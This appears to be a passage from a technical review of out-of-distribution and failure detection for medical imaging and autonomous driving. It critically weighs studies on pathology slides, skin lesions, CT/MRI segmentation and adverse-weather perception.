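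In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) compared unusual films with misread ones more directly. They trained classifiers for three findings on Stanford films and tested them on films from Boston, NIH and Spain. They calculated how much of each test film consists of broad shapes and how much consists of fine detail and noise. They then grouped films with similar profiles and treated any group of fewer than ten as outliers.

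The classifier's AUROC was lower on the outliers than on the main groups in at least six of the nine combinations of finding and hospital, but higher for two findings in Spain. An unusual profile was therefore often, but not always, a sign of worse performance.

Two features of the design weaken even this result. Halimi and colleagues looked for films that were unusual among those from the same new hospital, rather than unusual compared with the Stanford training films. If all of a hospital's films differed from the training data in the same way, none would stand out. The AUROC of a small group of outliers can also be far above or below average by chance. Halimi and colleagues did compare their larger groups with random groups of the same size, and AUROC varied more between the real groups, at times nearly twice as much. That is better evidence that image texture is related to errors, but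 it applies to groups of films and does not show that the method can identify a single misread film.

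## Tissue slides with new stains, scanners and diseases

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue, under a microscope or as scanned images. Laboratories usually stain the slices with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue or purple and the tissue around them pink. The exact shades depend on the chemicals, the thickness of the slice and the scanner, which also affects sharpness and fine texture. A laboratory can't avoid this variation just by keeping the same equipment. *Assessing the quality of whole slide images in cytology from nuclei features* cites an experiment in which the same scanner gave different results for the same slide at different times.

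### From patches to a slide-level alarm

A scanned slide can have a billion pixels or more, too many for a network to process at once. Software therefore removes the empty background and cuts the tissue into small square patches, typically a few thousand per slide. A network computes features for each patch, and a second step combines them into a diagnosis for the slide. Such classifiers can learn from slide-level diagnoses alone, so pathologists don't have to label patches (Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues, 2025, *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*).

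A detector also has to combine thousands of patch scores into one score for the slide, most simply by averaging them. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* takes the classifier's highest class probability for each patch, averages these over the slide and subtracts the result from 1. This score separated slides of the lung cancers the classifier was trained to recognize from out-of-distribution slides with an AUROC of 0.96. According to the preprint version, the out-of-distribution set was 698 slides of cancers from other organs.

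Averaging patch scores works less well when the unfamiliar tissue is a small part of the slide. Suppose a slide has 3,000 patches, of which 30 show a rare tumour and score 0.90, while the rest score 0.10. The slide's average is 0.108. If a slightly darker stain raises every patch on a healthy slide to 0.15, that slide scores higher than the one with the tumour.

Scoring a slide by its most unusual patch alone would catch the tumour but cause many false alarms. If one ordinary patch in 1,000 scored high by chance, about 95% of healthy slides with 3,000 patches would contain at least one such patch. Averaging a small group of the highest scores is a compromise.

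One version of the detector in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the ten patches that most resemble each known cancer and flags the slide if even those patches are a poor match. This is a sensible way to check that a slide shows one of the known cancers, but a slide that also shows an unexpected second disease would probably pass.

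### How far classifiers degrade on another scanner

*A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues, 2026) used breast cancer images of the same tissue from two scanners, an Aperio and a Hamamatsu. The researchers trained networks on Aperio images to grade how abnormal the cell nuclei look, then tested them on images from both scanners. Because both sets show the same tissue, differences in patients or stain can't explain a difference in the results.

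The table gives F1 scores for the best network trained on colour images and for a different network trained on greyscale images.

| Grade | Test images | Colour: Aperio | Colour: Hamamatsu | Greyscale: Aperio | Greyscale: Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 22 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The colour network's F1 fell by 45% for moderate changes and by 68% for severe ones. On the Hamamatsu images, it correctly graded only 3 of the 22 severe cases.

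These drops are probably larger than a hospital would see with a well-developed product. The network was already weak on severe cases, for which it had only 52 original training images, and a few images can change the result a lot. Srisermphoak and colleagues also left out random colour changes during training, a common way to make a network less sensitive to stain, because they wanted to measure its sensitivity without them.

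Converting the images to greyscale helped with the severe grade, but F1 for the moderate grade fell as far as it had with colour images. Colour is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. Scanners also differ in sharpness and contrast, which greyscale images retain.

Results for a new hospital varied even more. Srisermphoak and colleagues trained networks to recognise prostate cancer on slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and tested them on slides from Radboud University in the Netherlands. One colour network's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.11, and it found only 6% of the patches with cancer. Another's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.50. A greyscale network's F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.78, which suggests that the Dutch patches were easier to classify once colour no longer interfered. Each hospital contributed only five test slides, so these figures are not reliable estimates for either hospital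 as a whole.

### Whether a detector can tell which shifts do harm

Srisermphoak and colleagues did not test whether a detector would have warned of these failures. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared detected shifts with actual losses in accuracy. Their classifier labels patches as tumour or normal by comparing each one with short text descriptions. Their reference data were patches from three hospitals that used the same scanner. They then drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of two hospitals that used other scanners.

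All four measures of shift showed large changes at both new hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its normal variation at the first hospital and about 270 times at the second. The classifier's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second. An alarm based only on the size of the shift would have given the same warning for both hospitals, or a stronger one for the hospital where the classifier still worked.

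Guan and Zhou then measured the classifier's average confidence in each batch. Writing pᵢ for the predicted probability that patch i contains tumour, and n for the number of patches:

confidence = (2/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

The confidence score is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. Compared with the reference hospitals, confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 where accuracy fell and rose by about 0.1 where accuracy held. Guan and Zhou conclude that the two signals complement each other, because a shift in the images gives an early warning and a fall in confidence suggests that the shift is reducing accuracy.

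This is a sensible way to investigate an alarm, but the evidence comes from only two new hospitals. The 20 batches from each hospital share its scanner and stain, so they are close to repeats of one observation. If confidence had no relation to accuracy, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it moving in the right direction at both hospitals. Every batch also contained 50% tumour patches. In a clinic, a change in the mix of patients could by itself change the average confidence.

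Confidence is also a poor substitute for checking the images. In Kahya and colleagues' comparison, the energy score missed 76% of slides stained with immunohistochemistry, which marks particular proteins and looks very different from H&E. Their own detector missed almost none. A classifier can also be wrong with high confidence, as with the surgical robots in OpenMIBOOD. In that case, neither a fall in confidence nor a modest shift in the images would reveal the problem.

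### Tissue and diseases absent from training

Detecting an unfamiliar disease is a separate task, because the stain and scanner may match those in the training data. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained networks to distinguish normal lymph nodes from nodes with spread breast cancer, then tested them on nodes with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. An ensemble detected the lymphoma with an AUROC of 0.87. A single network with several output branches that can disagree needed less computation and reached 0.92.

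Later results were less encouraging. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites an AUROC of 0.81 for the best model in a 2023 study by Linmans and others, again with lymphoma as the unseen disease. It also cites a lung cancer classifier by Dolezal and others that estimated its own uncertainty but still gave a confident lung cancer label to 21.5% of slides showing other cancers.

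Linmans and others have also tried diffusion models, which need no disease labels. *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.87 on two tests with patches. These scores were higher than those of other methods that work without labels, but well below those of networks trained on examples of the disease.

Kahya and colleagues covered a wider range of diseases, testing their detector against 40 others on over 14,700 slides. It compares features from a pathology foundation model with a text description and one example slide of each known class. When the known classes were the two most common types of lung cancer, it missed 19% of pancreatic cancers from the same collection as the lung slides, while softmax confidence missed 79%. On rare lung cancers, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.80 for the Mahalanobis distance. However,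 the rare lung cancers came from a different collection than the common ones, so the detectors may have responded partly to how the slides were prepared.

A test on brain tumours avoids this problem because all the slides came from one collection. It treated seven rare tumour types as familiar and 118 other types as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC was 0.93 when it used features computed for the whole slide, but 0.75 when it worked patch by patch. Kahya and colleagues suggest that single patches lack the surrounding tissue needed to tell similar tumours apart.

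### A test on routine stomach and bowel biopsies

Dippel and colleagues came closer to ordinary hospital work by collecting stomach and colon biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Ten common findings, including normal tissue, gastritis and small benign growths, made up about 90% of the cases. The rest covered 56 diseases, including stomach and bowel cancers, lymphomas, cancers that had spread from elsewhere and parasitic worms.

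A network was trained to separate patches of common findings from patches of other organs, such as kidney, liver and prostate. This method, called outlier exposure, used healthy and diseased tissue from those organs as a substitute for unknown diseases. The training data included none of the rare stomach and colon diseases that the network later had to detect.

The table excludes the slides from other organs, which make up 2,901 of the full collection's 5,423 cases. Its AUROCs compare rare findings with common ones and come from a single split of the Berlin data.

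| Biopsies | Common findings | Rare findings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, stomach | 961 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Berlin, colon | 1,012 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Munich, stomach | 164 | 28 | 0.93 |
| Munich, colon | 63 | 94 | 0.85 |

Dippel and colleagues' main results for Berlin are similar, at 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. These are good results for such a varied group, but they don't show that the detector would find any particular disease. In Berlin, 23 of the rare diagnoses appear on only one slide each.

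Some diseases are hard to detect for the same reason as the brain tumours. In a small patch, a leiomyoma, a benign muscle tumour, can look like normal muscle, and some inflammation of the colon changes how the tissue is arranged more than how individual cells look.

The Munich slides came from a different scanner, and Dippel and colleagues did not retrain the detector for them. Performance held up well on the stomach slides but fell on the colon slides. However, before testing, they removed Munich slides with a kind of marked tearing they had not seen in Berlin. A detector in use would receive those slides too and might well flag them. On the Berlin slides with rare findings, damaged areas scored higher than ordinary tissue in about 76% of comparisons for the stomach and 81% for the colon. As with the chest X-ray classifiers, a threshold set in Berlin may also work badly in Munich even if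 the AUROC holds up.

The detector would still leave most of the work to pathologists. Researcher Frederick Klauschen estimates that AI could automatically diagnose about a quarter to a third of cases, according to *AI in medicine*, an announcement by LMU, the Munich university involved in the study. Pathologists would examine the rest, and the announcement says they would also have to confirm any disease the AI identifies. If 100 of 1,000 biopsies had rare findings and the software cleared none of them by mistake, rare findings would make up 13% to 15% of the remaining cases instead of 10%. The software would reduce pathologists' work mainly by clearing the most ordinary biopsies, and they would still have to search for the rare findings.

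Nobody can measure that saving from archived slides, because pathologists diagnosed them without the detector. Researchers would need pathologists to use it on new cases to find out how long they spend on false alarms, whether an alarm leads them to a cancer they would otherwise miss, and whether they look less carefully at slides without an alarm. Hospitals in Wales have done this with software that sorts stomach biopsies, although it looks for known diseases and is not an OOD detector. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* shows one case in which the software highlighted a cancer originally reported as a benign ulcer.

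### Sensitivity to stain and sensitivity to disease

A detector that responds to small changes in colour will also respond to harmless ones. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a detector for drug damage in mouse livers. Some of the healthy tissue with the most unusual scores was low in glycogen, a stored sugar, which made it look denser and pinker. Compressed tissue at the edge of a slice also had unusual scores, although neither the compression nor the low glycogen was a sign of disease.

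The best detector in OpenMIBOOD's tissue group responded mostly to stain and scanner and often missed new diseases. Dippel and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they changed the stand-in examples used in training. The AUROC for colon biopsies was 0.83 with cancer slides from a public collection and 0.88 with slides of other organs from their own hospital. They attribute the higher score partly to the network no longer being able to tell common findings from stand-ins by staining or resolution, although the hospital's slides also showed more varied tissue.

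Developers can reduce sensitivity to stain by randomly changing the colours of training images. Dippel and colleagues compared this with random cropping alone. For the stomach, colour changes raised the AUROC in Munich from 0.91 to 0.93 but lowered it in Berlin, the original hospital, from 0.96 to 0.94. For the colon, they raised it in Munich from 0.83 to 0.85 and made almost no difference in Berlin. Chance may explain some of these small differences.

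Training a detector to ignore shades of brown and pink should impair detection more for diseases that show mainly as a change in colour. The detector could easily miss pseudomelanosis, for example, one of the rare findings in the study, which is a brown pigment in the lining of the colon. Missing it would barely change the average score over many diseases.

### Stain normalisation as a remedy

Stain normalisation adjusts new images to match the colours of a reference set. A common method, by Reinhard and others, converts the image to a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour, then changes each channel's average and spread:

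new value = (old value − image average) × (reference spread / image spread) + reference average

Other methods estimate how much of each stain is present at every pixel and recolour the image with reference shades.

Dippel and colleagues normalised every patch with Reinhard's method, but some difference between hospitals remained. Averaging the scores of ten randomly altered copies of each patch raised the Munich stomach result from 0.88 to 0.93 but made almost no difference in Berlin. Every version they compared used normalisation, so the comparison does not show how much it helped.

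*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* warns that stain normalisation can fail when new slides look very different from the reference, and that it corrects only colour. It would not restore detail lost by a less sharp scanner. Converting images to greyscale is simpler, but Srisermphoak and colleagues did not compare it directly with stain normalisation, so a laboratory can't use their results to choose between the two.

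Normalisation can also remove signs of disease. A patch full of lymphoma cells is darker and more purple than average because it contains so many nuclei. If the software calculates the averages separately for each patch, it corrects this colour as if it came from heavy staining, making the patch lighter and pinker. Calculating the averages over the whole slide reduces this risk, because a small tumour has little effect on them.

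Methods that generate a new version of the image also risk adding or changing details. When Linmans and others used diffusion models to reconstruct slides, the models replaced abnormal tissue with more benign-looking tissue. This helps a detector that compares the original with the reconstruction. But if a normalisation program passed on only the new image, the same change could hide a tumour from both the classifier and the detector.

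A laboratory that uses normalisation should therefore also check the original images, because a detector that runs only on normalised images may miss a failing staining machine. Checking only the originals may send pathologists many healthy slides with an unusual tint. With one detector on each version, technicians could deal with changes in stain and pathologists could review tissue that still looks unusual after normalisation.

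## Rare conditions and changed protocols in skin, CT and MRI images

Most skin diseases are rare, but together they account for many cases. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of remote consultations in which 26 conditions made up about 80% of cases and hundreds of others made up the rest. A classifier trained on those 26 has no correct label for about one patient in five. Doctors encounter these rarer diseases in practice, as they do the rare findings in biopsies.

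### Unknown skin lesions

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a 2019 competition in which the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested skin lesion classifiers. The organisers gave 64 teams 25,331 close-up images covering eight diagnoses, then tested their algorithms on 8,238 new images. Some of the new images showed other diagnoses, which the algorithms were supposed to label "unknown".

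The algorithms did better than 18 dermatologists on most of the eight known diagnoses. But they recognised only 6% of the unknown lesions, while the dermatologists recognised 26% and picking one of the nine labels at random would have found 11%. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the unknown lesions malignant, which would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

The scoring gave teams little reason to work on detecting unknown images. The organisers ranked algorithms by the share of images they classified correctly in each category, averaged over the nine categories. An algorithm that never labelled an image "unknown" therefore lost only a ninth of the possible score, although about a quarter of the test images belonged to that category.

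It is hard to tell how much classifiers have since improved on this test. Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, label a lesion "unknown" if the highest softmax probability is below 0.6. Their classifier, which uses the patient's age, sex and lesion location as well as images, was 70% accurate overall, compared with 56% for a similar network that used only images. But overall accuracy can rise without any improvement on unknown lesions, and they tested their later changes only on the eight known diagnoses.

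Guha Roy and colleagues at Google used examples of rare diseases in training. They had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. They split 199 rare conditions into 68 for training the detector, 66 for tuning it and 65 for testing it. The common and rare cases came from the same collection, so differences between sources are less of a concern.

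Their classifier has a separate output for each of the 26 common conditions and each of the 68 rare training conditions. The OOD score is the total probability it gives to the rare ones:

score(x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the 68 rare conditions c

A new rare disease may not fit any of the 68 rare conditions used in training well, but it still gets a high out-of-distribution score if the classifier spreads most of the probability among them. To encourage this, Guha Roy and colleagues penalized the classifier during training for putting probability in the wrong group, common or rare. The penalty helped when its weight was small, but with ten times that weight, the classifier's accuracy on common conditions fell from 74% to 51%.

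On the 65 test conditions, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 without any rare examples in training, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.68. The new method reached 0.79, and an ensemble of five networks using it reached 0.83. This is a clear improvement, but the ensemble's FPR95 was still 61%.

Training on more rare diseases improved detection. The AUROC rose steadily from 0.73 with 17 rare conditions to 0.79 with all 68, and Guha Roy and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. They also point out that their test may be harder than clinical practice, where the detector would have seen some of the rare diseases in training.

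### Outlines of lung tumours

Doctors often want an outline of an organ or tumour from a CT or MRI scan, for example to plan radiotherapy. A segmentation network produces one by classifying each voxel (a 3D pixel) as part of the target or not. If the scan is unsuitable, the network may outline healthy tissue or a different disease.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) built RF-Deep, an out-of-distribution detector for a network that outlines lung tumours (*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*). They pretrained the part of the network that computes features on 10,432 CT scans, then trained the whole network on 317 lung cancer scans that radiologists had outlined.

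RF-Deep cuts out four cubes, each 128 mm wide, around the places the network marks as tumour, and condenses the network's features for each cube into 1,488 numbers. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, then estimates how likely each cube is to come from an unfamiliar scan. The average of the four estimates is the scan's OOD score. This approach works only if the network marks something as tumour, which it did on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans.

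The test set had 140 familiar scans, which showed lung cancer and came from a separate collection, and 1,916 unfamiliar scans. The near-OOD scans showed chests with blood clots in the lungs or chests of patients without COVID-19. The far-OOD scans showed kidney cancer or healthy abdomens. The table gives the share of unfamiliar scans each detector missed when the threshold let 95% of familiar scans pass.

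| Detector | Lung clots | No COVID-19 | Kidney cancer | Healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 38% | 49% | 23% | 34% |
| Largest logit | 40% | 42% | 18% | 31% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45% | 59% | 3% | 3% |
| RF-Deep | 15% | 26% | 0.1% | 0% |
| RF-Deep, without examples of the tested kind | 26% | 43% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

RF-Deep's main results depend on outlier exposure. Its random forest trained on lung cancer scans and on unfamiliar scans of the same kind as the test scans, but from different patients. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained it on only the other three kinds of unfamiliar scans, RF-Deep missed 43% of the chest scans without COVID-19. The largest logit, which needs no unfamiliar examples, missed 42%. RF-Deep still did better on lung clots, but its AUROC lead over the largest logit shrank from 7 percentage points to about 2, and the confidence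 intervals overlapped.

Both the examples and the network's own features helped. A random forest trained on the same scans, but with standard measurements of the outlined region's shape and texture instead of the network's features, missed 41% of the scans with clots.

RF-Deep makes most sense as protection against mistakes a hospital can predict, such as sending an abdominal scan to the lung software. About 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans were enough to reach an average AUROC above 0.90. It offers less protection against a chest disease that was not included among the unfamiliar scans. The good near-OOD results may also partly reflect where the scans came from, since every kind of unfamiliar scan came from a different collection.

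### Simulated artefacts and real patients in brain MRI

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) tested one detector on simulated artefacts, such as motion and noise, and on real differences between patients and scans. The study's classifier, trained on 274 scans, distinguishes two grades of brain tumour in adults on T1-weighted MRI.

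A normalising flow is a network that reversibly transforms data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because each step is reversible, it can calculate how probable an image's features x are under the training distribution. If z is the transformed version of x:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first term measures how typical z is of the bell-shaped distribution, and the second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around x. The method treats scans with a low log p(x) as unfamiliar. Like the nearest-neighbour score, it does not require the features themselves to follow a bell-shaped distribution.

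| Unfamiliar scans | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of simulated artefact | 750 | 0.91 |
| Other body parts | 230 | 1.00 |
| Other scan types: FLAIR, T1 with contrast agent, CT | 300 | 0.94 |
| Children with brain tumours | 99 | 0.81 |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 60 | 0.60 |
| Other brain conditions, or healthy adults | 620 | 0.68 |

Over all these scans, the AUROC was 0.85, against 0.81 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.47 for softmax confidence. But more than a third of the unfamiliar scans had simulated artefacts, and many others showed a different body part or were a different type of scan. For the remaining 779 scans, which differed in the patient or the disease, the average AUROC is only 0.70.

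The detector therefore did much better on simulated artefacts than on real differences between patients. It would have to flag 85% of the in-distribution scans to catch 95% of the African ones. The African scans differ from the training data in image quality and in how the disease presents, so there were differences to detect despite the low score. Strokes were just as hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.59.

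However, natural shifts are not always harder to detect than simulated ones. The detector recognised CT scans almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC for simulated loss of resolution was only 0.62. Researchers also choose how strong a simulated artefact is, so the same kind of artefact can be easy or difficult to detect. Average performance on simulated artefacts is a poor guide to how a detector will handle a new group of patients.

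The result is more credible because 80 of the 155 scans in the familiar test set came from a Swiss hospital that supplied no training data. A detector that flagged scans from every new hospital would have flagged these too and scored lower.

### What brightness alone can detect

An intensity histogram counts how many voxels in a scan have each level of brightness, but doesn't record where they are. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, nevertheless found that histograms could compete with detectors based on deep networks.

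Their method standardises each scan, computes its histogram, reduces it to fewer numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. They tested it on two segmentation tasks, outlining small lung growths on chest CT and benign tumours of the hearing and balance nerve on brain MRI. The table gives the share of unfamiliar scans missed when 95% of familiar scans pass. "Network features" is a nearest-neighbour method that uses the segmentation network, and "synthetic anomalies" is a network trained to find artificial defects.

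| Unfamiliar scans | Histogram | Network features | Synthetic anomalies | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, other scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| MRI, another brain tumour | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% |
| MRI, healthy brains | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| CT, heads | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| CT, abdomens | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| CT, COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| CT, other scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |

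Across all 13 tests, including six with simulated defects, the histogram method missed about 25% on average, compared with 31% and 38% for the two best deep methods.

A good result on this test is weak evidence that a detector has picked up an unfamiliar disease. A brightness histogram can't recognise a brain tumour by its shape or position, yet it missed none of the scans of the other brain tumour, even though Vasiliuk and colleagues had chosen them from the same scanner model and with the same scan type. A deep detector may be using the same brightness difference. A detector that measured only the volume of the predicted tumour missed 1%.

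The histogram worked much better for new MRI scanners than for new CT scanners. This is probably mostly because CT brightness follows a fixed scale based on how much tissue weakens the X-rays, while MRI brightness has no such scale and varies with the machine and its settings.

Simulated defects can be easy to detect for the same reason. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses histograms to find patches of uniform brightness in a challenge's example scans. All the voxels in such a patch have the same value, so they add a tall spike to the histogram. According to *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), an early version of the histogram method came second at detecting abnormal scans in the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge. In Vasiliuk and colleagues' tests, histograms also detected every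 scan with simulated patient movement. Lotfi and colleagues' perfect score on movement may therefore not have required a normalising flow.

Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend histograms as a baseline to expose such shortcuts. They also question whether a detector should always flag an unfamiliar scan. A segmentation network often correctly outlines nothing on a healthy brain, but a detector still scores better on the test if it rejects the scan.

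### When only a few scans fail

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided that problem by defining an OOD scan as one that the network outlined badly. In the terms used here, this is failure detection. They worked with archived liver scans, whereas a 2026 audit examined a liver model in clinical use. They measured the quality of each outline with the Dice score:

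Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (voxels in the predicted outline + voxels in the correct outline)

A scan counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 95%, or below 80% for one network that almost never reached 95%.

A segmentation network produces so many features that the Mahalanobis distance is hard to compute. For one MRI network, the calculation took more than two and a half hours and did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48). Woodland and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce each scan's features to 256 numbers. The calculation then took under three seconds, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. The nearest-neighbour distance achieved an AUROC of 0.87 without reduction and 0.94 after averaging neighbouring features.

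The table gives the best AUROC for each method. The first two rows use the same type of network, and the last two use nnU-Net.

| Scans | Test scans | Failures | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, small test | 27 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, large test | 352 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, large test, nnU-Net | 352 | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 248 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

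The distance methods look strong on MRI and weak on CT, but some of these figures rest on very few scans. The second row includes only seven failures. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.87 runs from about 0.70 to 1, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 is not meaningful. Even a detector that caught all seven could still miss up to 35% of such failures in the long run.

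The third row has the opposite problem, because only three scans counted as good. Most of the "failures" were probably usable, since the average Dice score was 90% and Woodland and colleagues consider 80% acceptable. At a threshold that caught 90% of the failures, the nearest-neighbour method raised no false alarms on the three good scans, but with so few scans, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 63%.

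Woodland and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.00 for many of these results, but this shows only that repeating the calculation on the same scans gives the same answer, not how much the results would change with different patients. The 352 scans came from 71 patients, and scans of the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are less certain than if each scan had come from a different patient. The AUROCs are probably also somewhat too high, because Woodland and colleagues report the settings that worked best on the test scans.

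Large collections of rare diseases can also contain too few cases of each disease to measure a detector's sensitivity for it precisely. Guha Roy and colleagues tested 937 cases of rare skin disease, enough for a fairly precise overall average, but these covered 65 conditions, an average of about 14 cases each. If a detector flagged 12 of 14 cases of one disease, its sensitivity for that disease could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. If it flagged 120 of 140, the range would narrow to about 79% to 91%, but a hospital that sees the disease a few times a year might need decades to collect 140 cases.

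## Bad weather, night and unfamiliar places in driving data

Camera images can differ from the training data even when they show only familiar kinds of objects, which is called covariate shift. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole scene, darkness hides much of it, and road markings and buildings vary between countries. A faulty camera that blurs its images also causes covariate shift, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

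Detectors that score pixels or boxes are poorly suited to this problem, because in fog no single region stands out. Researchers instead give one score to a whole frame or a few seconds of video, and compare it with the range of scores from normal driving. That score would barely change if a tyre were lying in the road, so a car needs both kinds of monitor. The car can steer around a tyre, but in fog it has to slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.

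Networks that do well in rain are not necessarily good at finding unknown objects. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) compared segmentation networks from several research teams. Their scores in real rain had almost no correlation (−0.04) with their scores for finding unknown objects.

### How much worse perception gets

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow in Switzerland. They labelled every pixel, using photographs of the same places in clear daylight to identify things that the weather or darkness hid. They kept only scenes with intense conditions, so the losses are probably larger than on an average rainy day.

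*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to test five object detectors trained on clear daytime US images from BDD100K. The table gives results for one of these detectors, YOLO11m, and for a segmentation network, HRNet. Segmentation scores are the average overlap between predicted and correct areas, and detection scores are average precision, both in percent.

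| Network | Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes (clear days) | 80 | 38 | 45 | 35 | 21 |
| HRNet | ACDC | – | 75 | 78 | 76 | 65 |
| YOLO11m | BDD100K (clear days) | 68 | 69 | 52 | 52 | 32 |

Night is the worst condition for both tasks. Fog more than halves HRNet's score but does not affect YOLO11m's. All five object detectors lost 3% or less in fog, but 50% to 63% at night. A car could therefore need a fog alarm for one of its networks but not for another.

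The fog result also suggests that the change of country and camera did little harm to the object detectors, since the foggy images differ from the training images in those ways too. The night result is less certain than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of YOLO11m's drop in performance at night comes from buses and trucks, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's average precision fell by 22% for cars and 35% for pedestrians.

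Most of HRNet's drop in performance on ACDC comes from its training data. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81% on Cityscapes and 75% on ACDC. Developers who can collect images of a condition should usually train on them. A monitor is more useful for conditions they didn't expect or couldn't collect images of.

### Another city, or just another street

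A driving network can plan worse paths in a new place, even in ordinary conditions. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. When trained only on drives in Boston, SparseDrive had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three parts of Singapore. The collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. People drive on the left in Singapore, and the recordings from there may include more night driving, so unfamiliar streets are not the only possible cause.

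Unfamiliar streets seem to lower performance within a city too. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared driving networks on the same test scenes, with and without other drives from those places in the training data. Networks that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without those drives. A simple network with no view of the road lost only 1.5 points, so most of the sensor-based networks' drop probably comes from perception.

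### Simulated weather is an uneven substitute

Developers often simulate bad weather because real examples are hard to collect and label. *SHIFT* (2022) compares how simulated and real conditions affect the same type of segmentation network, trained on daytime images from either a simulated or a real dataset.

| Collection | Loss in rain | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER (simulated) | 11% | 7% |
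| SHIFT (simulated) | 35% | 49% |
| BDD100K (real) | 22% | 57% |

One simulator makes rain look easier than it is and the other makes it look harder, but both underestimate the effect of night. The night figure from real images may be too high, though, because Sakaridis and colleagues report serious labelling errors in BDD100K's images of adverse conditions.

The BRAVO challenge included ordinary Cityscapes scenes with simulated raindrops on the lens. The winning network scored 73.9 on these scenes and 67.3 on ACDC's real conditions, on a scale that combines accuracy with the quality of the network's confidence estimates. Across the submissions, scores in real rain correlated more strongly with scores in real snow (0.97) than with scores on simulated raindrops (0.80). A plausible reason is that drops on a lens do not reproduce a wet road or a dark sky.

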